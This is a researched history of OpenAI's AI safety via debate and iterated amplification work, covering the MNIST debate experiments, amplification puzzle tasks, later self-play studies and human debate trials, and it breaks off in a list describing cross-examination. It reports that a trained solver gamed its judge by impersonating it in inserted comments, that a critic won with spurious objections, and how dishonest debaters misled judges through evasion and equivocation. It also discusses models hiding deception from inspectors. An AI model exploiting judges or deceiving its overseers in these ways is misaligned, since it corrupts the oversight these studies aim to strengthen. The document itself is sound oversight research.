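# OpenAI's case for AI safety via debate and iterated amplification, 2018–2020

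## May 2018: the supervision problem and the proposal to train AI by debate

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check unaided. OpenAI's safety team proposed both in 2018 and spent the next two years testing parts of them. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who decides which one wins, and each system trains to win. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of the system being trained. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the debate proposal first, in the May 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. They had come up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

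Both methods address the difficulty of teaching AI systems what people want. A system learns from a training signal, meaning the labels, rewards or verdicts that mark its behaviour as good or bad. The rules supply that signal in chess, but for most other work people have to supply it, usually by demonstrating the task or rating what the system did. Ratings stop working once the rater cannot tell good work from bad, because training then strengthens whatever looks good to the rater. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the examples of a system acting in a computer-security environment and a system coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person watching either might have little idea whether it was doing the right thing.

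Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help the person needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture or steering a robot arm to pick up a block, and a system can learn these by imitation. A person can judge other tasks without being able to perform them. Hardly anyone could drive a robot's joints through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one. In still harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and the person needs another system to point it out. But the alleged flaw may be spurious and the person may be unable to tell, so someone has to look for flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism of the criticism. This regress naturally ends in an argument between two opponents that continues until the person knows enough to decide.

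### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

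The judge follows a simple instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters choose their own answers, so the rules don't force anyone to defend a false one. The debate is needed only to produce the training signal, so after training a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone). They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains by competing against copies of itself, will find strategies close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Finally, they hope the resulting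 debaters will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to prefer the unsafe systems. Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) relies on much the same hopes. Its argument requires that the system has become good at debate and that being good at debate makes it mostly honest. It also requires that the honesty lasts through deployment and that the deployment can tolerate some errors.

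The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind.

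A complete case for either place would cover beaches, the weather in February, the merits of Hawaii and much else. The tree of all possible statements and replies would be far too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path through this tree, which can stand in for the whole because each debater picks the most damaging reply at every step. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so once the passport objection falls, the judge can discount the ones she left out. For the same reason, a debater that abandons its argument halfway and switches to Hawaii has conceded and should lose. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game through to the final count.

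But the inference is less reliable when the players are weaker. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, he can't bring them up, and the traveller goes to Alaska for a bad reason.

Some questions can't be answered in a short debate. For those, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The balance is awkward, because debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

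### What optimal debate could decide

The paper uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far such a game could extend a judge's abilities. It replaces the human judge with $H$, any procedure that runs in polynomial time. The running time of such a procedure grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual standard for "fast".

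The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that $H$ can answer alone. NP consists of the questions for which $H$ can check a supplied solution, just as a completed sudoku is quick to verify even if it took hours to fill in. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly a very long running time, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

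These classes line up with ways of training. Learning from demonstrations corresponds to P, since the system cannot go beyond what the person could have answered. Learning from ratings corresponds to NP: the system finds some $x$ that the person could not have found, and the person checks it, so the answer to question $q$ is yes if $\exists x\, H(q,x)=1$ ("there exists an $x$ that the judge accepts"). Now let Bob reply. Alice wins if she has a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$, which in symbols is $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)=1$. Every further statement adds another "there exists" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob:

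$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. This gives the paper's theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE problem into an alternating formula. In the debate, Alice chooses the values after each "there exists" and Bob chooses the values after each "for all".

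Counting primes shows how this works. Checking whether one number is prime is fast, but checking every number up to a very large one is slow. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob challenges that half, Alice splits it again, and so on.

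| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four challenges, the judge has done some small sums and only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. If she had hidden the extra prime elsewhere, the challenges would have led to that number instead. If she had said 6 and split it truthfully, every line of challenges would have ended at a number she had described correctly. Doubling the range adds only one challenge. For primes up to $2^{200}$, a debate needs 200 challenges, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{100}$ steps.

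The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so that Alice can state the right totals and Bob can see which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later set out to weaken this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The 2018 paper presents the result as an analogy and does not predict that practical systems will solve every problem in PSPACE. Still, the analogy gives a reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn.

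It has its own gaps. The halving trick also works for checking a long simulation, with Alice stating the midpoint and Bob choosing the half that contains the error, but only if every step is deterministic. When steps involve chance, Alice can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together produce a very improbable result, so Bob has no single false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left that problem open. Also, $H$ applies its rule without error, whereas a human judge may keep a false belief whatever the debaters say.

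### Debates over handwritten digits

In 2018 language models could not yet hold an argument, so the paper's experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only 4 or 6 of the non-black pixels. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it so that it could not adapt to the debaters. On random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6.

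An honest debater argues for the true digit and a dishonest debater for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels. They can't fake pixels, but they can choose the ones that help their case. Each debater was a tree search rather than a trained network, and it ran 10,000 trial continuations per move, using the judge to score them. This approximates very strong play but leaves open whether trained debaters would reach that level.

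In the main version, the dishonest debater names its digit before the game starts, and the judge decides only which of the two named digits looks more likely. The experimenters played one game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them succeeded. In the other version, the dishonest debater does not commit to a digit and wins whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits is wrong.

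| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Honest win rate, lie named first | Honest win rate, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The headline result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, overstates the benefit of debate because the two figures come from different tasks. The judge guessed among ten digits for the lower figure, where chance gives 10%, and chose between two for the higher one, where chance gives 50%. The version with the lie left open is a closer comparison because it gives the judge the same ten-way task as the random pixels. In that version, debate adds 11.5 percentage points with 4 pixels and 15 with 6, which is still a real gain considering that an opponent picked half the pixels. The result depends a good deal on who moves first. With 4 pixels and the lie left open, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when moving second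 and only 51.0% when moving first, hardly better than random pixels.

The experiment also lacked an obvious control, a single advocate with no opponent. A later reworking, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds one. Its judge sees 4 of an image's 36 patches, and the advocate commits to whichever label it can most easily convince the judge of, true or not. With a frozen judge, the lone advocate picked the true label less often the harder it searched, by 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. Adding an opponent stopped the decline. But full-strength debate never beat a lone advocate with no skill at choosing patches by more than 2.9%, and using such an advocate amounts to pooling the judge's guesses over random patches. When the judge could also learn from the games, debate and the lone advocate performed about equally well. So the opponent seems to protect a naive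 judge from exploitation, but the results on these images show little sign of the extra power that the PSPACE theorem attributes to debate.

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The two players talked freely to a judge who could not see the photograph, and each revealed one pixel. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win these informal games, even though the staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

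### Self-play with language models

None of this tested whether self-play would settle on optimal play, because tree searches do not learn. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why it should, and they described how it could fail. If both debaters became honest, they could lose the skill of exposing lies, and one could then go back to lying and win for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still finds very little work that analyses learning in debate, and the closest earlier models leave out the need to learn what persuades the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead proposes rules under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In principle, that is an easier target for training than an equilibrium in which the best reply depends on the opponent's strategy.

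*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, though the debaters had to argue for assigned answers. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the system choose its own answer in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. The trained model plays both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder.

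Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for instance by impersonating it in inserted comments. The solver's rewards kept climbing while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and staying near the peak probably matters more, since on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also pitted debaters from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear sign of the cycles raised as a concern in the 2018 paper. Training with a critic was slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

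Debate achieved these results only with a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote at greater and greater length and soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in the team's blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but could cut off a proper explanation of a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless the designers restrict the players. They also discuss a July 2026 experiment with a similar design that supports this view. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews this line of work, still lists preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

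The critic did not become honest either. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, when it quibbled about the wording of the problem if it had no better objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who may argue a bad case as long as the solver's answer ends up correct, though they had hoped for better arguments than writing in capitals and claiming catastrophic flaws. This aim is narrower than the 2018 hope that both debaters would tell the truth.

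Researchers also disagree about how much self-play contributes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and criticisms and favouring those the judge scored highest. On 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions, adding a critic generally improved the answers, but selecting stronger criticisms brought no significant further gain. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary runs in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia's procedure never updates the system's weights and could have missed a small effect with so few questions. Both teams used problems whose answers a program can check. It remains untested whether the benefit carries over to the work for which the 2018 paper proposed debate, where no such check exists.

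## October 2018: iterated amplification and its test on five algorithmic tasks

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for work that nobody can demonstrate or judge as a whole, such as designing a transit system. The method has a person split the problem up, whereas debate relies on an opponent to bring out what the judge needs to know.

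OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the method assumes a person can break any piece of the task into smaller pieces, a step known as decomposition, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. Someone who could never defend a whole computer network might still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two could interact. After many more divisions, that person only has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

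### How the training works

Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the system in training $X$, and write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of $X$. Given a question, $H$ thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of $X$ answers it. $H$ reads the answer and then asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ answers the original question. $X$ is then trained to produce the same final answer directly.

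At the start $X$ answers at random, so $H$ is effectively working alone. $H$ can still answer the easiest questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. With that help $H$ can answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ then learns to answer too. The answers $X$ learns from stay a little better than its own because a person who can consult several copies of $X$ should do somewhat better than one copy. As $X$ improves, the copies improve too, and so do $H$'s answers.

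Training needs far more answers than a person could give, so Christiano and colleagues add a model $H'$ that imitates $H$. Four processes run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers sample questions with help from $X$, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that $H$ produces.
2. $H'$ trains to predict those decisions.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
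4. $X$ trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

$H'$ has much less to learn than $X$, since it only chooses subquestions and combines the replies. But $H$ must keep supplying new examples, because $X$'s replies change during training and $H'$ has to predict how $H$ would react to them.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned similarly, by using search to improve on its own moves and then training to imitate the search. But the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas amplification has no external score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how $H$ divides questions and combines the replies. For a transit system, this includes deciding which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues want $X$ to learn these value judgements along with the skill. But if $H$ combines answers badly, $X$ will learn that too, and there will be no score by which to detect the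 mistake.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the system that the process would produce if $X$ could imitate its target perfectly. It would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting other people, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it would take unlimited data, model size and training time. The trained system answers in one go, without running through such a tree, and may have found quite a different route to the answer. Christiano and colleagues welcome this, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

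### The fifth power of a permutation

One of the test tasks uses permutations, which are rules that send each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose a permutation $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3 and 3 to 1, and swaps 5 and 6. The task is to find $\sigma^5(1)$, the number reached by starting at 1 and applying $\sigma$ five times.

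$H$ can look up any single step and always gets the true answer. For odd powers, $H$ uses the rule

$$\sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big)$$

which for the fifth power means $k=2$:

1. $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$, and $X$ answers 7.
2. $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(7)$, and $X$ answers 8.
3. $H$ looks up $\sigma(8)$, finds 3, and gives 3 as the answer.

$X$ then trains to answer 3 when given the original question. It could already give the second powers because $H$ had worked those out earlier with two look-ups and no help. Once $X$ can give the second and third powers, $H$ can use them to work out the fourth to seventh, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the sixty-third.

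Mistakes on easier questions can also cause mistakes on harder ones. If $X$ had given 2 for $\sigma^2(1)$, $H$ would have continued from the wrong number and $X$ would have trained on a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues found that $X$ was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system was a little less accurate than $X$ was on questions one level easier. On these tasks the losses were small enough for training to succeed.

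### Results on the five tasks

Every task was a puzzle with a known solution, and a hand-coded algorithm stood in for $H$. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever $X$ could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data, a threshold that can also be checked without the true answers.

| Task | Typical question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
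| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Evaluate the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does $x$ end up after $k$ steps? | Make two jumps of half the length | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the function's values add up to over all inputs matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 and then 1 in the first gap, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing $x$? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
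| Shortest path | How far is it from $s$ to $t$? | Find the first stop and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trained on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It took about twice the computation per question because $H'$ and $X$ had to generate the training answers.

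Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed the thousands of calls in the table. $X$ still trained on a huge number of examples, but the system generated them itself, so an expert had to supply far less. A team of people could conceivably provide 24,000 decompositions, but not tens of millions of worked solutions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more decompositions than these puzzles, since predicting a person's choices might require a high-quality language model.

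In the shortest-path task, $X$ comes closest to learning without being told how, because the algorithm has no rule for finding the first stop on a route. The algorithm takes one candidate from $X$ and a second either from $X$ or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It then uses $X$ to estimate which of the two is closer to the destination and keeps that one. $X$ gradually learns good routes from these comparisons, which depend on its own estimates of distance. The only true answers it receives are about which points are neighbours.

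Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiments. Because an algorithm split the questions, the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions people would produce. The designers could also choose training questions that covered every subquestion in advance, which would be much harder in an open-ended domain. Finally, $X$ learned by imitation, whereas many important uses would probably need a reward derived from the amplified system's judgements. The results therefore support the claim that the loop can be stable without an outside score, provided someone already knows how to break down the problem.

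### Can people take real problems apart?

Christiano and colleagues argue that people can often break a hard question into easier ones, and give the example of comparing two transit designs. $H$ might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness breaks down into which groups of passengers each design serves badly, how many journeys people are likely to make and how often delays would occur. Estimating construction cost breaks down into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. $H$ then weighs the answers, perhaps with more help from $X$.

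The breakdown need not be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ together do only 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if the task is hard to do in parallel. Each copy is trained only to answer the question it is given, so the copies have no competing career or departmental interests. Human organisations have all these problems and still often outperform individuals.

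This is a good argument that one round of amplification can help, but the method needs the gains to continue over many rounds. The gains could level off, or $H$ and $X$ could settle on a wrong answer that further thought does not correct. Amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, so it can succeed only if people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

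Some understanding may be impossible to divide among people. If the members of a large team knew only arithmetic, and each worked for a single day and left notes for the next, it is hard to see how they would design something that depends on calculus unless one of them came to understand calculus. They could perhaps succeed by following rules whose purpose none of them grasped, as the man in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment produces Chinese sentences without understanding any. But then nobody on the team would know what the result was for, so their good intentions would not guide it, and the team as a whole might not serve good ends even though every member meant well.

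The best reply is that harmful aims must have a source. If the copies of $X$ are not pursuing anything harmful, and combining them adds ability without adding a search for harmful results, the whole should be safe too. This is easier to defend than the general claim that safe parts make a safe whole, but the condition is demanding, and puzzles with known solutions cannot show whether difficult intellectual work meets it. The two sides could make progress by agreeing on simple tasks for which they predict different results, and trying them.

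Imitation raises a separate worry, that an imperfect copy of a careful person might go wrong in ways its overseer can't see. A perfect copy would be as careful as the person, but a system would already have to be extremely capable to make one. Amplification therefore needs a further safeguard. In one version that Hubinger describes, the amplified system regularly inspects $X$ for deceptive behaviour, using tools that look inside the model. The inspector is at least as strong as the system $X$ was imitating, but $X$ might still become stronger than that system, or hide its deception too well for the inspector to detect.

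### Why debate can be shallower

The debate paper gauged the reach of its method using PSPACE, a class of problems that can be defined in two ways. Debate corresponds to the definition based on adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to the one based on recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory the two methods should be able to answer much the same questions.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification by dividing amplification into three modules: an Answerer that answers questions, a Questioner that produces subquestions, and a Checker that combines the replies. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge. The Questioner has no counterpart in debate, because it learns to imitate a person's subquestions, whereas a second debater trains to beat the first.

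This difference affects how deep the process must go. Suppose there are 1,000 holiday destinations and the person can only compare two at a time. Amplification works like a knockout tournament, with about ten levels of comparisons. A debate needs only two statements, in which Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists. Bob is trained to find the most damaging alternative, whereas amplification's Questioner imitates a person and can't tell which of the other 999 destinations to ask about.

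Irving and colleagues would close the gap by training the Questioner adversarially, rewarding it for subquestions that help the Checker expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner could then ask about the better destination immediately. This training also makes the two methods' assumptions about people more alike. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, while ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a person has to think of the questions. With adversarial training, a person no longer has to think of them. However, the Questioner becomes another powerful system trained to win, which is less reassuring than one trained to imitate a person.

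### Later tests of decomposition

The first research used human participants. Ought (2020), a research organisation, had them evaluate arguments piece by piece. They told true claims from false ones no better than chance when an argument was not broken down. They did better than chance when it was broken down by one or two levels, but still caught only some of the invalid arguments.

OpenAI's largest attempt to apply the idea was book summarisation. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level without having to read the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

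Wu and colleagues call this an instance of iterated amplification, with two important differences. A fixed procedure divided the text, so nobody had to find a decomposition. They also never trained a model to go directly from a book to its summary, the step where $X$ would learn to do the work of the whole tree.

They tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a mark readers also gave some human summaries, but the model's average was well below the human average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Training on the whole tree of tasks worked no better than training on the first small branch, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Errors at the lower levels of the tree built up at the higher levels.

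Some errors came from dividing the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The final summary can also omit a slow build-up of resentment entirely if each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary. Such cases support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting", since a better model reading the same passage would still lack the context.

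Later work on language models has made more progress in preventing errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests a system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A system that errs on 1% of steps would be expected to fail after about 100 steps. This one completed more than a million without a mistake by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps and having models vote on each one. However, like the tasks in the 2018 experiments, the puzzle is easy to divide into smaller parts.

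Finding the right division is harder, and researchers increasingly leave it to the models. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having people divide tasks is hard to scale to complex ones, and proposes training a stronger AI system to do it. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models divided a task and sent the parts to further model calls. They often recovered from a bad first division, but it still affected the final result, and showing them worked examples helped a great deal.

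Delegation between models doesn't reliably improve results either. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that it has little advantage over a single agent when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, and that adding agents or levels doesn't reliably help. Even on separate factual questions, which should suit delegation, *Lost in Delegation* (2026) finds no consistent gain in accuracy. The coordinating model receives too little of the others' work to judge their answers well. Passing on their full records might fix this, but would undo the saving that made delegation attractive. These studies divide work when the system is in use, without training a model on the combined answers, so they test the decomposition assumption more than the 2018 training loop.

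*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used people again, but with the roles reversed. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, people answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for reading long passages and by 10 for factual search. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, though that figure comes from at most about 15 questions.

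There was no gain in detecting deception, for a reason that matters more to amplification. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subquestions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering the subquestions never saw the question they were supposed to help settle.

A follow-up tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each part served it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared groups of three raters on 3,957 safety-related items. The groups were 64.5% accurate with this form of delegation and 62.5% accurate without help. But on the items that Gemini, the model they were paired with, got wrong when working alone, they were 21.8% accurate with delegation and 36.2% accurate without help. On one of the eight datasets,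 the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison was observational, and the effect varied considerably between tasks. Still, a person in $H$'s position has to notice when $X$ is wrong, and people in this study did so less often when the model had divided the work for them.

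## 2019–2020: debates between people and the invention of cross-examination

Debate also depends on a person noticing when a more knowledgeable system is wrong. In 2018 OpenAI had tested debate only with a neural network as judge and in some informal games about photographs. Language models were too weak to hold a real debate in 2019, so the team had people play the debaters. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) had proposed such experiments and called on social scientists to help design them, since most AI safety researchers had no training in how people reason.

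Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out would become less biased, but one who enjoys having the bias confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. Debate might then work only above some threshold of judging ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it. In an early trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

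*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work in the second half of 2019, explains why experts can stand in for machines. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and so would rewarding a machine with superhuman knowledge of physics in the same way. Rules that can't get helpful answers from human experts are therefore unlikely to get them from a more capable machine. Barnes and colleagues accepted that even if the rules worked with people, they might still doubt whether the rules would work with superhuman debaters.

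### From free text to structured rounds

The first design resembled an ordinary debate. Two people took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were to read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. Because the workers tended to rush, the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

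Barnes and colleagues decided to improve the rules before measuring them carefully. They dropped the statistical comparison and set a demanding target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They would try a set of rules, find out how a dishonest player beat it, and revise the rules.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces its own weight in water.) One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Suitable questions were hard to find. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed the answer but the debaters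 could not easily explain it.

Barnes and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure, and neither does *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 follow-up, so there is no way to tell how close the judges came to 90%. In an April 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The work mainly produced a record of the tactics that defeated each version of the rules.

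The first of these tactics was evasion. In one free-text debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant, and changed the subject with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Sometimes the dishonest debater began by dividing the problem in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer.

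A more attentive judge would not necessarily have helped. As Barnes explained to Filan, when two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules should make use of their knowledge. The team replaced free text with structured rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Together with the statement it supports, the argument can't exceed 250 characters.
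2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose it.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

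Having both debaters write at the same time removes any advantage from going first or last. It also lets the honest debater always make a case instead of spending the whole debate attacking the opponent's.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accept therefore counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses. Looking for a single lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments. But the assumption could cause trouble in training, because if both debaters start out partly dishonest, a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

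### The melting iceberg

The character limit also left debaters too little space to define their terms, which made it easier for a dishonest debater to change a term's meaning depending on which claim was under attack.

One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" has at least two reasonable meanings here:

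| Meaning of "its displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of ice below the waterline | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Volume of ice and air below the waterline | No | Yes |

The argument works only if one meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither does. But the debate follows only one objection at a time, so the dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning answers it. They can claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air if the honest debater disputes that the water would spill over.

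The honest debater could ask for a definition, or explain that the other debater had used the word differently a round earlier. Neither worked reliably within the limit, and the explanation was hard for a judge to follow. Displacement is a simple idea compared with much of physics, but even there "iceberg" and "weight" also had several readings. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also had to be brief.

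### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need in advance, but no list could cover everything an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what has happened since. The team called this cross-examination:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
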